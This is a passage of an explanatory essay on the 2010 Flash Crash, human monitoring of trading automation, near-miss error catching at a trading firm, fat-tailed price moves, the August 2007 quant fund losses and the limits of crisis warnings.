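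High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and soon tried to sell them again, often to one another. They passed 27,000 contracts around in about 14 seconds, according to *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a summary of the official findings by the trade publication FOW. This could speed up the original sale, because the fund's algorithm tried to sell more when trading volume rose. If 50,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 4,500 in the next. If fast traders passed the same contracts back and forth until the volume reached 100,000, it would try to sell 9,000, even though no new buyers wanted to keep them.

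The warning signs were hard to see. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC official giving his own views, describes how orders to buy E-minis fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to 15,000 by 2:40 p.m. and only about 1,000 some four minutes later. But the orders closest to the current price, which traders could observe, stayed stable for most of the day, and the gap between the best prices to buy and to sell stayed very narrow while prices plunged. Someone who judged liquidity by those two signs would have thought the market was more liquid than it was.

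The steepest fall began at about 2:42, and the E-mini lost nearly 5% in three and a half minutes. At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices began to rise almost immediately after the pause, and the E-mini was back at its earlier level by 2:55.

Many individual shares reached their lowest prices after the E-mini had started to recover. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50. The household goods company Procter & Gamble was down 23% in one minute and 36% in the next. Berman thought it significant that nobody in the entire market had put up another $25 million to buy its shares at the 23% discount. The price rose by more than 25% over the following five minutes, so anyone who had understood what was happening could have made a large profit.

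SEC staff spent that summer interviewing people at market makers, high-frequency trading firms, brokers and exchanges about what they had done. Many had cut back or stopped trading because prices were moving too fast and they were reaching their loss limits, position limits or system capacity. They also didn't know whether the prices on their screens were real. They couldn't trade safely on wrong data, and didn't necessarily want to trade even if the data were right. FOW quotes the official finding that some feared a "cataclysmic event" they hadn't yet heard about. Some firms switched to trading by hand but could manage only a few securities that way.

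These people noticed the crash easily, and many of them had time to make a decision, but they couldn't find out the cause. Even the SEC, with access to firms' records, needed three months to complete its analysis of the share-trading data. A trader therefore has to decide how to respond to a crash like this without knowing what caused it.

Human traders did help in one part of the market. The New York Stock Exchange still had a few "specialists" on its floor, whose traditional duty was to buy when prices were falling and sell when they were rising. Min and Borch report an earlier finding by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie that these specialists curbed some of the turmoil. They only had to keep trading when others were leaving, which didn't require them to trade faster than the algorithms or discover the cause of the crash.

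### What set it off?

Officially, the large sale started the crash, but the timing does not fit perfectly, because the fund sold about half of its contracts after 2:45, when the price of the E-mini was already recovering. Berman answered that the order did its damage indirectly, by changing how other traders behaved, and that this effect took several minutes to spread through the market. Aldrich and colleagues, who analysed the order book to the millisecond, also found the official explanation consistent with their data.

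Aldrich and colleagues were more sceptical of a later charge against Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. American prosecutors alleged that he had contributed to the crash by "spoofing", which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to mislead other traders. A typical step in his alleged strategy was to add offers to sell 2,400 E-minis at prices some way above the market. Aldrich and colleagues estimated that such a step would lower the price over the next few seconds by at most 0.0135 basis points, where a basis point is a hundredth of one percent. The E-mini fell about 500 basis points before the pause, some 37,000 times as much. They accepted that they couldn't rule out an indirect effect, in which his orders prompted other people's algorithms to leave.

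Researchers also disagree about the role of faulty data. The New York Stock Exchange's public price feed ran more than 20 seconds late on average for several stocks, while the feed it sold directly to trading firms was about 8 milliseconds late. Many firms' systems detected a mismatch and automatically stopped trading. The CFTC and SEC concluded that these pauses did not play a dominant role. Berman noted that most of the firms that supplied liquidity traded on the direct feeds, which suggests that the delays mattered little. But Min and Borch explain that some firms used the public feed to check the direct ones, so a delay could shut down an algorithm even if it never used the public feed to set its prices.

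Aldrich and colleagues found another delay, in reports of off-exchange trades in a popular fund that tracks the S&P 500. Such trades made up nearly a fifth of the fund's volume that day. The delay grew to 90 seconds, at which point the data feed began to mark the reports as late. The market recovered at around the same time. Traders may have left because they distrusted the data and come back once the feed showed which prices were old.

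The delays started at about 2:42:45, slightly after the steep fall had begun, so they may have deepened the crash but probably didn't start it. The feed began to mark the late reports shortly after the five-second pause, so it is hard to tell which of the two helped prices recover. Aldrich and colleagues did not settle whether the delays helped cause the crash or resulted from the frantic trading, and they suggested that the pause may have been necessary for the feed to catch up.

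### When prudence makes a fall worse

A firm that stops trading because its data look wrong is behaving sensibly, but Min and Borch argue that many firms stopping at once for this reason can make a crash worse.

They explain this with normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that have both complex interactions and tight coupling. Interactions are complex when parts affect each other in ways that people don't expect or can't see. Parts are tightly coupled when a change in one quickly forces a change in the next, leaving little time to intervene. He added that safety devices can make such a system more dangerous, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

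A simple example is a stop-loss order, which limits a firm's losses by selling automatically when the price falls to a set level. Suppose one firm's order takes effect at $95 and pushes the price down to $94, which triggers a second firm's order that pushes it to $93. The firms can't foresee this, because stop-loss orders stay hidden until they take effect.

High-reliability research offers more hope than Perrow did, but it mostly looks at organisations one at a time. Judged as a single firm, Tyler Capital succeeded when it used its kill switch. But if every market maker had done the same during a market-wide fall, hardly anyone would have been left to buy. Min and Borch therefore think that careful firms are necessary but that market-wide rules are needed too.

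Aldrich and colleagues simulated a market with two high-frequency traders and a third participant representing everyone else, which shows how much the withdrawal of ordinary traders could matter. Whenever the price had just dropped by two steps, a fast trader sold to everyone offering the best price and then offered to buy one step lower, so the two fast traders could drive the price down together. A crash or upward spike counted if the price moved by more than 5% in about a minute. When the third participant took 80% of the turns, none of 100 simulated markets crashed. At 60% of the turns, 45 crashed, and at 10%, 80 did. With extra selling pressure to represent the Waddell & Reed order, the numbers rose to 2, 54 and 92. The fast traders follow falling prices because Aldrich and colleagues designed them to, so these figures aren't estimates of how often real markets would crash. But they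 do show that the departure of ordinary traders can turn a small decline into a collapse, even without bad news or a faulty algorithm.

This also suggests why a pause by the exchange can help even though pauses by individual firms do harm. A market maker that withdraws removes an offer to buy but leaves other people's selling algorithms running. When the exchange stops all trading in a contract, it stops the sellers too and gives buyers a few seconds to return.

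## Why do people lose track of automation they are watching?

Knight's staff left 97 warning e-mails unread, and Citigroup's trader overrode a list of 711 warnings. People who supervise aircraft and industrial plants have made similar mistakes for decades, which suggests that carelessness is not the only cause. People who have been watching a system intervene more slowly and less effectively than people who have been operating it, which engineers call the out-of-the-loop problem.

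*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) divides the problem into lapses of vigilance, excessive trust, lost situation awareness and fading manual skills. People can lose awareness even while paying attention, because their idea of how the system works is out of date or the system does something they didn't expect.

### How people fall out of the loop

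People struggle to keep watching for rare events. Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Kaber and Endsley point out that the workload of monitoring can also be too light and too heavy at once, because the person has little to do but many indicators to scan. A trader watching five figures for each of 20 algorithms has 100 numbers on the screen and, on most days, no reason to act on any of them.

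People check automation less when they trust it. In 1987, a Northwest Airlines crew tried to take off from Detroit without extending the flaps and slats, the parts of the wing that give extra lift at low speed. The warning system that should have alerted them failed, they hadn't checked for themselves, and the crash killed all but one of the people on board.

Such trust is hard to avoid because it is usually justified. Suppose a trader checks an algorithm's position once a minute throughout an eight-and-a-half-hour trading day, and the algorithm goes wrong once a year. The trader will make more than 125,000 checks for each fault found. Anyone with other work to do will start to check less often, and will rarely miss a fault by doing so.

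People who oversee AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, take similar shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced software developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. The paper also describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve one step after another stop paying attention to what they are approving.

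Unused skills fade too, but the evidence for this in trading is thin. The claim that traders were losing the instincts they had developed on trading floors came from the only one of Beunza and colleagues' fourteen interviewees who didn't work in computer-based trading. The interviewers thought that traders might no longer need those instincts in automated markets. Another interviewee said that floor traders needed presence and quick arithmetic, whereas people who trade through a screen need quantitative and technical skills. The older skills matter if a firm expects its staff to trade by hand when the algorithms stop, as some firms did in the Flash Crash, but much less if staff only have to press a kill switch.

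A person's mental model is their idea of how a system works and what it will do next. In trading, this model may be incomplete from the start. An interviewee told Beunza and colleagues that each researcher at his firm knew only his own part of the trading strategy, so that nobody who left could copy the whole, and that only one or two people could see all of it. This secrecy may leave the person on duty unable to explain what the algorithms are doing together. Some smaller brokers may understand their algorithms even less, because they get them from larger firms.

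Mental models also go out of date. Trading firms introduce new algorithms every few weeks, and the fault at Knight lay in a function the firm had stopped using nine years earlier. Beliefs about the market can become outdated too. In late 2011, one interviewee said that the Flash Crash was "not something that can happen in Europe", because European exchanges interrupt trading with an auction when a price moves too far. But in 2022, European share prices fell sharply within minutes of Citigroup's mistaken sales.

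Even someone who knows a system well can misjudge what it is about to do if the same input means different things in different modes. In 1992, an Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg. According to a presentation by Endsley's company, SA Technologies, the crew may have wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. At a typical approach speed, that angle means descending only about 800 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended about four times as fast as intended. The Citigroup trader made a similar mistake by typing a value into the box for quantity.

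Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it. In the 1980s, a Boeing 747 flying over the Pacific gradually lost power in one engine. The autopilot compensated, so the pilot didn't realise how serious the problem was. When the autopilot stopped compensating, the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered control.

Something similar could happen on a trading desk. Suppose a faulty algorithm keeps buying shares while a second algorithm, which controls the firm's overall risk, sells an equivalent amount of an index, so the firm's total exposure looks normal. When the second algorithm reaches its limit and stops, a large and growing exposure appears on the screen with no obvious cause, long after the fault began.

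### Testing what happens when automation stops

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* credits an account of this problem to Endsley and Kiris, who published an early experiment on it in 1995. People did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules to reach a decision, and some had more control over the task than others. After the system failed, people with poorer situation awareness took longer to make decisions.

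Full automation mainly weakened people's understanding of the relevant information, which they could still perceive. Knight's staff were in a similar situation when they saw a growing position and couldn't explain it. Endsley and Kiris thought this most likely happened because people had stopped working through the problem themselves and begun to process information passively. Their understanding suffered less when they were left more control.

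Kaber and Endsley tested ten levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. They divided a task into four jobs: monitoring the display, working out the options, choosing one and carrying it out. At each level, they assigned these jobs differently to the person, the computer or both.

Thirty students did a task in which coloured boxes moved toward the centre of a screen at different speeds. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and received penalties for any that reached the centre. They couldn't eliminate every box, so they needed a strategy. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of these, the automation cut out three times without warning, and the student had to work manually for a minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the screen three times and asked what was on it, what it meant and what would happen next.

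The students got through the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer helped to carry it out, and did worse when they worked out the options with the computer. But *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), the fuller account of the study, reports that people recovered less well from a failure if the computer had been carrying out the task for them. Trading algorithms do the same job, so the automation that helps most on a normal day may also leave people badly prepared for a failure.

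People had better situation awareness and less work when the computer chose among the options, so automation doesn't always reduce awareness and may even improve it by freeing people to look around. These trials couldn't test much of what worries people about trading, because ten minutes is too short for a skill to fade, and students who have just experienced one failure are unlikely to become complacent about the next.

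These results raised hopes that moderate automation would offer most of the benefits while keeping people involved in the task. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes the evidence for this as sparse and mixed. Onnasch and colleagues later combined the results of 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. More automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but made people less aware of the situation and worse at handling failures. These harms were most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing what to do.

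High-frequency trading is well past that point, and firms can't hand the choice of individual trades back to people without giving up speed. They can still give people slower decisions to make. A trader who adjusts an algorithm's settings throughout the day has to think about how it is behaving, so may be better prepared for a failure than someone who only watches for alarms. None of these experiments tested that on a trading desk.

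### Can a better display help?

*Modeling Automation With Cognitive Work Analysis to Support Human-Automation Coordination* (Li and Burns, 2017) reports another remedy that the meta-analysis tentatively suggested. Well-designed "ecological" displays might weaken the trade-off or even reverse it, so that more automation would improve performance both in routine work and during failures.

An ecological display shows how the parts of a system depend on one another and what limits they work within, to help people reason about faults that the designers didn't foresee. For the market maker in the first section, an ordinary screen might show only a position of 40,000 shares. An ecological display might also show the limit of a few hundred shares and the flow of completed purchases and sales, so a trader could quickly see that the purchases were going through and the sales were not. Knight's screen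 didn't show the position limit.

In *Exploring Automated Trading*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Waterloo in Canada, Li tested such displays on a simulated trend-following algorithm. Trend followers buy when the price has been rising and sell when it has been falling. In a moderately automated version, people had some freedom in how they traded. In a highly automated version, they had to monitor an unfamiliar algorithm as it traded and detect its faults. Li compared an ecological display with a conventional one in both versions.

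Twenty-four people took part in the first experiment. Li expected the ecological displays to improve performance and situation awareness without increasing workload. But they improved neither trading nor fault detection, and they led people to make riskier trading decisions. There seemed to be a trade-off between awareness and workload that depended on the degree of automation, whichever display people used.

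For the second experiment, Li corrected design flaws in the highly automated version, kept the displays the same and recruited another 24 people. This time the ecological display significantly improved fault detection in that version. The most likely explanation is that a good display can't make up for badly designed automation. But Li used different people in the two experiments, and with groups this small, some of the difference could be due to chance. The improvement was also statistically significant but may not have been large.

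*Improved Monitoring Performance of Financial Trading Algorithms Using a Graphical Display* (Li, Wang and Burns, 2018) found that a hybrid display, combining conventional charts with new graphics, helped people detect failures only when the old and new parts gave consistent support. The participants had a basic understanding of computer algorithms. The work closely resembles Li's thesis, including a change to the algorithm between two stages, so it is not strong independent confirmation. This further condition is still plausible, since Citigroup's trader also had inconsistent information and relied on the wrong field.

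Research on displays in other fields often tests how people respond to a computer's proposals. In six of the 17 studies in the review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, people did this by, for example, accepting or rejecting a suggested route for an aircraft. Traders can't approve each high-speed trade, so the more relevant test is whether a display helps them notice that an algorithm that has been trading for some time has gone wrong. Li's fault-detection task comes closer to that.

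### What computer-based traders say they watch

The traders and executives whom Beunza and colleagues interviewed said little about following individual trades. They wanted to know whether conditions still suited their models. One said that his firm had to shut its models down if market data arrived late, because the models would be using unreliable information. Another regularly asked friends at banks whether people were still trading, how much was being traded and whether their trading desks were busy or waiting. He said he didn't care which way they were trading. He needed to know whether other people were still taking part in the market, because that affected how much his own firm should trade.

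Many of the signals that something strange was happening came from other people. For one interviewee, the first sign was usually a burst of messages in traders' chat windows. Others telephoned the exchange or checked its status page. One complained that these pages were sometimes wrong, and sometimes crashed during a fault because everybody opened them at once.

This informal network can find faults that automatic monitoring misses. An interviewee who ran a trading venue described calling its members about a data problem. One member was glad of the call, because it turned out that someone at the firm had accidentally switched off an automatic protection across all of its markets.

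Still, a trader who sees a burst of messages learns only that other people have noticed something. The burst can't give an early warning if everyone waits for somebody else to react, and the senders may not know the cause either. The interviewers also suspected that traders who had worked together and relied on the same trusted friends would tend to think alike. Such traders might all make the same mistake in a crisis.

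Ordinary faults give people some practice. One interviewee said that several times a month, something went wrong with one of the outside firms his business depended on. Staff who deal with outages that often are unlikely to forget how to handle them, but they may still be unprepared for a different kind of fault.

### Who catches the mistakes?

Leaver and Reader studied an energy trading firm that made about 37,500 transactions a year, or about 150 per working day. This is much slower than high-frequency trading, but the firm's records show how people catch mistakes when they have time. Between January 2013 and January 2015, staff voluntarily reported 750 incidents, equal to about 1% of the firm's transactions.

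Slips and lapses, such as typing errors, contributed to 61% of these incidents, problems with situation awareness to 51% and poor teamwork to 40%. An incident could have several causes. More than half of the awareness problems were failures of attention, such as entering a price and a volume the wrong way round. Only 7% involved misinterpreting information. Routine mistakes at this firm were unlike the emergency at Knight, where the main difficulty was understanding what was happening.

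Simple slips usually did no harm because somebody caught them. Poor awareness and poor teamwork was the combination that most often led to an actual failure.

The later study, *Near misses in financial trading*, looked at how people caught mistakes. It drew on 1,042 reports from January 2014 to January 2016, of which 42 described actual failures and 1,000 described near misses. The researchers classified each near miss twice, once by what had caused the error and once by what had stopped it:

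| Factor | Helped cause the error | Helped catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Slips and lapses | 52% | 0.2% |
| Computer systems and their use | 21% | 15% |
| Teamwork | 21% | 65% |
| Situation awareness | 13% | 46% |
| Leadership | 11% | 2% |

Typing mistakes and memory lapses caused many of the errors, but people also caught most of them. Leaver and Reader credited "roles and responsibilities" in just over half of the cases where teamwork helped. They give the example of an error that gets past the first check and is found when a colleague, or the back office that processes the trades, checks it again. When awareness helped, it was most often because someone had gathered the right information.

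These figures don't show how reliably people catch errors, because every near miss is by definition an error that was caught, and nobody can report one that went unnoticed. The 46% for situation awareness is also partly true by definition, since a person can't stop an error without becoming aware of it in some way.

The two studies are also hard to reconcile. Situation awareness problems contributed to 51% of incidents in the first but only 13% in the second, although the reporting periods overlapped by a year. The second study left out actual failures, which can explain at most part of the gap. Near misses made up 70% of the first study's incidents. If 13% of those had involved poor awareness, as in the second study, that would be about 9% of all incidents. Even if all of the remaining 30% had also involved poor awareness, the total would be only 39%.

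Either the incidents changed or the researchers classified them differently. The second explanation is plausible because classifying an incident takes judgment. Agreement between two coders on awareness problems was 0.72 in the first study and 0.50 in the second, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Leaver, who classified every incident, also worked at the firm.

All the reports came from one company and described mistakes that staff were willing to report. Most involved people entering and processing deals, not supervising algorithms. The studies are good evidence that colleagues can catch slow, ordinary mistakes, but little evidence that a lone trader would catch a runaway algorithm.

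### Watching and checking

Laboratory evidence suggests that people are poor monitors of automation, but trading records show them catching hundreds of errors. Both can be true because the people who caught errors were often doing something other than monitoring. Someone in a back office who compares a trade with the original agreement has a specific task and knows what the answer should be. The Citigroup trader also had a specific task, and discovered the mistake in the order while checking whether a colleague had booked a client's trade correctly. The trader knew roughly what position the bank's risk screen should show, whereas the people watching the bank's alerts had no such figure for comparison.

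This fits the idea that active work keeps people aware, although no one has directly compared watching with checking on a trading floor. But being busy is not enough. The students in Cartlidge and Cliff's experiments were trading throughout, and nobody noticed the bug in the robots, perhaps because the students' own task didn't require them to check whether the robots' prices were right.

Automation can also unintentionally remove useful checks. Leaver and Reader warn that automating the daily calculation of profits and losses could make errors harder to spot. Traders who work out the day's profit by hand may notice that a trade looks wrong, but they have less reason to look at individual trades if they receive a finished total. Moving risk staff to another city could have a similar effect, because their cooperation with traders was often important in finding errors.

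The out-of-the-loop problem is therefore a reason not to rely on people even when they have time to react. During a failure that lasts for minutes, the person watching may still be slow to notice it or unable to explain it. Regular checks help only if the damage grows slowly enough. At Knight's average rate of loss, the firm could have lost $100 million between careful checks made ten minutes apart.

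## How rare are market crashes?

Regular checks help only if the person checking can recognise trouble. The rarity premise is that traders see too few serious crashes to learn to recognise one. Whether that is true depends on what counts as a crash.

The briefest kind of crash, the ultrafast extreme event, happens more than ten times a day, according to Cartlidge and Cliff. Flash crashes that hit a whole market are much less common. Well-known cases include US shares in May 2010 and April 2013, the pound in October 2016 (when it fell more than 6% against the dollar in two minutes), the dollar against the yen in January 2019, and European shares in May 2022. That makes five in twelve years across several markets, so someone who trades in only one of them may have seen one or two. The count is rough because there is no agreed threshold for how far or how fast prices must fall.

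Financial crises are rarer still. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) compares three lists of crises since 1950. In any given country, a crisis began on average once every 25 years in Baron, Verner and Xiong's list, every 28 years in Reinhart and Rogoff's, and every 38 years in Jordà, Schularick and Taylor's. The estimates differ partly because the lists cover different countries and years. For the countries and years that all three cover, the estimates range from about 29 to 36 years.

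| Event | How long it lasts | Roughly how often |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrafast extreme event | Less than 1.5 seconds | More than ten a day |
| Market-wide flash crash | Minutes | At least five from 2010 to 2022, across several markets |
| Fall of a fifth or more in the Dow Jones index | One day | Once since 1929, in 1987 |
| Financial crisis in a given country | Years | Once in 25 to 38 years |

The number of banking crises also depends on the definition. Laeven and Valencia (2026), in *Systemic Banking Crises Database*, count 164 worldwide from 1970 to 2025, including borderline cases. They normally require serious distress among banks and at least three of six kinds of government response, such as nationalising large banks or guaranteeing their debts. The failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse in March 2023 don't qualify, although someone working at Credit Suisse that month would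 still have learned something about crises. Emergency lending to Credit Suisse, for instance, was 4.5% of the Swiss banking system's liabilities, and it had to exceed 5% to count as one of the six responses.

### Why large moves are less rare than they seem

If daily price changes followed a normal distribution, the bell curve that describes people's heights, very large changes would practically never happen. Real price changes have fat tails, meaning that very large changes are much more common than a bell curve implies.

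Gopikrishnan, Meyer and colleagues, in *Inverse Cubic Law for the Distribution of Stock Price Variations*, analysed every trade in the three major US share markets in 1994 and 1995. For large moves, they found that the probability of a price change $r$ bigger than some size $x$, in either direction, is roughly

$$P(|r| > x) = \frac{a}{x^3}$$

where $a$ is a constant. Doubling $x$ makes $x^3$ eight times as large, so a move twice as large is about eight times rarer.

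Suppose an index moves by 5% or more on one trading day in 500, or about once every two years. The cubic law then implies a move of at least 10% about once every 16 years and one of at least 20% about once every 128 years. Under a normal distribution, a move of at least 10% would occur about once every six million years.

Gabaix (2016), in *Power Laws in Economics*, makes the same comparison in standard deviations, a measure of how far a quantity typically strays from its average. A move of 10 standard deviations is 125 times rarer than a move of 2 under the cubic law, but about $10^{22}$ times rarer under a normal distribution. He adds that in a market of about 1,000 stocks, a 10-standard-deviation move happens almost every day.

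Gabaix, Gopikrishnan and colleagues (2005), in *Institutional Investors and Stock Market Volatility*, report that the crashes of 1929 and 1987 fit the same law as smaller moves, so crashes may not need a special theory. They suggest that large investors cause many big moves, even without important news. In their model, a trade's effect on the price grows with the square root of its size, so a move twice as large takes a trade four times as large. Trade sizes have fat tails with an exponent of about 1.5, so a trade four times as large is about $4^{1.5} = 8$ times rarer. A move twice as large is therefore also about eight times rarer, which matches the cubic law. Researchers still disagree about whether the square root is exactly right.

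The law describes only how often moves of each size occur, and two falls on the same curve can have quite different causes. Traders might learn something about big crashes from ordinary bad days if big crashes are scaled-up versions of small ones, but the law does not establish that they are.

The exponent of 3 is also an approximation. *Does the Power-Law Advantage in the Tails Outweigh the Global q-Gaussian Description?* (2026) warns that estimates depend on where the researcher decides the tail begins and can vary among markets and time scales. *International Financial Markets Through 150 Years* (2025) finds fatter tails for losses than for gains, so large falls are more common than equally large rises.

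Markets can fall sharply without a financial crisis. Japan's Nikkei index fell 12.4% on 5 August 2024, and the S&P 500 lost about 10% over two days in April 2025. Falls this large are very rare, but Laeven and Valencia's database, which runs to the end of 2025, lists no banking crisis that began in either year.

### How many crises fit in a career?

Suppose crises begin at random in a trader's country, on average once in 25 years. A ten-year career then includes 0.4 crises on average. The chance of seeing none is $e^{-0.4}$, or about 67%. The chance of seeing exactly one is about 27%, so only about 6% of traders would see two or more and be able to compare them. Even a forty-year career would have about a 20% chance of including none. If crises instead come once in 38 years on average, about 77% of ten-year careers include none.

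Crises come in waves, so working in several countries helps less than it would if crises struck each country independently. Laeven and Valencia point to waves in Latin America in the early 1980s, after the breakup of the Soviet Union, during the Asian crisis and during the global crisis of 2008. Someone who covered ten countries in 2008 might have seen several crises at once, but those crises would have had much in common.

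For financial crises, then, the rarity premise is right: most traders will have little or no experience to learn from.

### What happened from 2007 to 2012?

Home prices and household debt in the United States rose quickly in the early 2000s. By early 2007, subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit records, were in trouble. Two Bear Stearns funds that had invested in credit collapsed in June, and in July another fund, Sowood, lost more than half its value and sold its portfolio to a rival. Credit became scarcer. In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and governments in the United States and Europe rescued many other banks.

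In 2010 Greece needed an international rescue, and doubts about government debt spread to other euro countries and the banks that had lent to them. The pressure began to ease after July 2012, when the president of the European Central Bank promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro.

The dates 2007–2012 make sense if the global financial crisis and the eurozone crisis were two stages of one crisis. Greenwood and colleagues note that Jordà, Schularick and Taylor treat them that way for European countries, whereas Baron, Verner and Xiong count the eurozone crisis of 2010–2011 separately. Laeven and Valencia use 2007–09 for the global crisis alone. The trouble continued after 2012 in some countries. Cyprus restricted bank withdrawals in 2013, and Greece did so in 2015. A trader who worked in Europe throughout has lived through one crisis or two, depending on the list.

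### August 2007: a slow crisis reaches fast traders

In the second week of August 2007, some of the world's most successful automated share funds suffered record losses. These funds used computer models to buy some shares and bet against others in roughly equal amounts, so that their gains and losses from a rise or fall in the whole market would largely cancel out. Some held shares for only seconds and others for much longer, so only some of their trading was high-frequency.

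The funds had mostly stayed out of mortgages, and the share market was fairly calm when the losses began. By 8 August, one Highbridge fund was down 18% for the month. A Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week. The bank's chief financial officer, David Viniar, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

Outsiders couldn't see the funds' trades, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple, similar strategy. Each day, it bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and bet against those that had done better. If the average share had risen 1% and one share had fallen 2%, the strategy bought an amount of that share proportional to the 3-percentage-point gap. It made money when prices reversed and lost money when they kept moving in the same direction.

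| Date in August 2007 | Simulated strategy | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +0.50% | +2.42% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +0.04% |

Over the whole week, the strategy lost only 0.43%. Real funds did much worse because they had borrowed heavily. The strategy's average daily return had shrunk from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, so funds needed to borrow more to earn what their investors expected. In a second paper, Khandani and Lo (2008) calculated that one typical portfolio would have lost about 31% on 8 and 9 August if the fund's positions had been eight times its capital.

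They think the losses began when one or more large funds had to sell in a hurry. Suppose funds A and B own the same shares, which they consider cheap, and have bet against the same shares they consider expensive. When A closes its positions, it sells the cheap shares and buys back the expensive ones. The cheap shares fall and the expensive ones rise, so B loses on both, while the market as a whole barely moves. If B then closes its positions to limit its losses, its trades cause similar losses at fund C, which holds the same positions.

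A similar spiral drove the wider crisis. Khandani and Lo cite the economist Markus Brunnermeier's argument that expected mortgage losses were about as large as the wealth lost when US shares fall by 2% or 3%, a drop that is not very unusual. The mortgage losses did much more harm than such a drop because falling prices led lenders to demand more collateral, which forced borrowers to sell and pushed prices down further.

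For the 2008 paper, Khandani and Lo used records of about 805 million trades to time the funds' selling more precisely. They found signs of a first wave from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on 1 August and a larger one from the market open until about 1 p.m. on 6 August. To see how market makers fared, they simulated a strategy that bought recent losers and sold recent winners every five minutes. It usually made money, but it lost a little on 6 and 7 August and far more on the 8th. Khandani and Lo infer that high-frequency funds saw more selling coming than they could absorb and cut back that day. Unlike official market makers, those funds had no duty to stay, and when they pulled back, there were fewer buyers for everyone else's shares.

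Prices rebounded on Friday, probably because the forced selling had ended and new money had come in to buy. Funds that had kept their positions recovered most of their losses, while those that had already reduced them missed part of the recovery.

Managers had days to decide what to do, so human reaction time had little to do with this. They had difficulty because each fund knew only its own positions and couldn't tell how many others held the same ones. In 2007 Khandani and Lo wrote that some people in the industry knew what had happened, but a year later they thought that even the people directly involved might not have understood the wider situation.

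There may have been a warning, though Goldman Sachs's asset managers said afterwards that they saw no obvious early signs. Khandani and Lo estimated that by 26 July, a trade of $5,000 moved prices as much as a trade of about $353,000 had on 2 July. Someone tracking how much trades moved prices might have noticed that liquidity was disappearing, without knowing why.

Khandani and Lo stress that the explanation is tentative because all their evidence is indirect. The first seller may have needed cash to cover mortgage losses, or several managers may have independently decided to borrow less as a precaution.

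Viniar's figure probably reflects faults in the risk models more than bad luck. If moves of more than 2 standard deviations happen on one day in 20, the cubic law implies a 25-standard-deviation move about once in 150 years. Several in a row would be almost impossible if each day were independent. More likely, the models relied on data from when fewer funds followed the same strategies, so they underestimated how much prices could move.

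### Why is the last crisis a poor guide to the next?

Even traders who remembered August 1998 could have been unprepared for August 2007. In 1998, Russia defaulted on its debt, and forced sales brought down the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management and hurt other funds that traded bonds. Forced sales caused losses in much the same way in 2007. But Khandani and Lo found that their simulated share strategy showed no sign of stress in August 1998. A manager who drew on that experience could reasonably have concluded that this kind of share trading was safe in a credit crisis.

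The causes of crises also change. The global crisis of 2008 began inside the financial system, but most of the 13 episodes that Laeven and Valencia have added since their 2020 update began with shocks from outside it. The fall in oil prices from late 2014, for example, damaged banks in Angola, Azerbaijan and Chad.

New rules and technology can also make old lessons out of date. After 2008, regulators made banks build up more capital in good times, which they could draw on in bad ones. Laeven and Valencia credit these reforms, together with government support, for the absence of a wave of banking crises during the COVID-19 pandemic. Online banking has made it easier for depositors to withdraw their money. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, nearly a quarter of its deposits. A banker who expected queues outside branches would have overestimated the time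 available to respond.

Still, crises have some things in common. In 1998, 2007 and 2010, there was heavy selling and a shortage of buyers. Sornette and von der Becke argue in Foresight's *Crashes and high frequency trading* (2011) that flash crashes strongly resemble earlier crashes but happen faster. They expected more flash crashes in more markets, and the pound and the yen later had them. Traders may therefore be able to learn the general pattern from past crashes, even if they can't learn where the next one will start or how quickly it will spread.

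### Can warnings make up for rarity?

An alarm could help people who have never seen a crash, but rarity makes alarms unreliable too. Suppose a crash happens once in 2,500 trading days, or about once every ten years, and an alarm that checks the market daily sounds on 99% of crash days and 1% of other days.

In an average ten-year period, the alarm will almost certainly catch the one crash, but it will also sound on about 25 of the 2,499 ordinary days, so only about 4% of its warnings will be correct. For half of its warnings to be correct, it could sound on only about one ordinary day in 2,500.

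Warnings work better when they cover a longer period and concern something more likely to happen. Greenwood and colleagues studied financial crises in 42 countries between 1950 and 2016. When business lending and share prices had both risen unusually fast over three years, or household lending and home prices had, a crisis followed within three years about 40% of the time. When neither lending nor prices had risen unusually fast, the figure was about 7%. These results count against the view, expressed by several of the officials who handled the 2008 crisis, that such crises are unpredictable.

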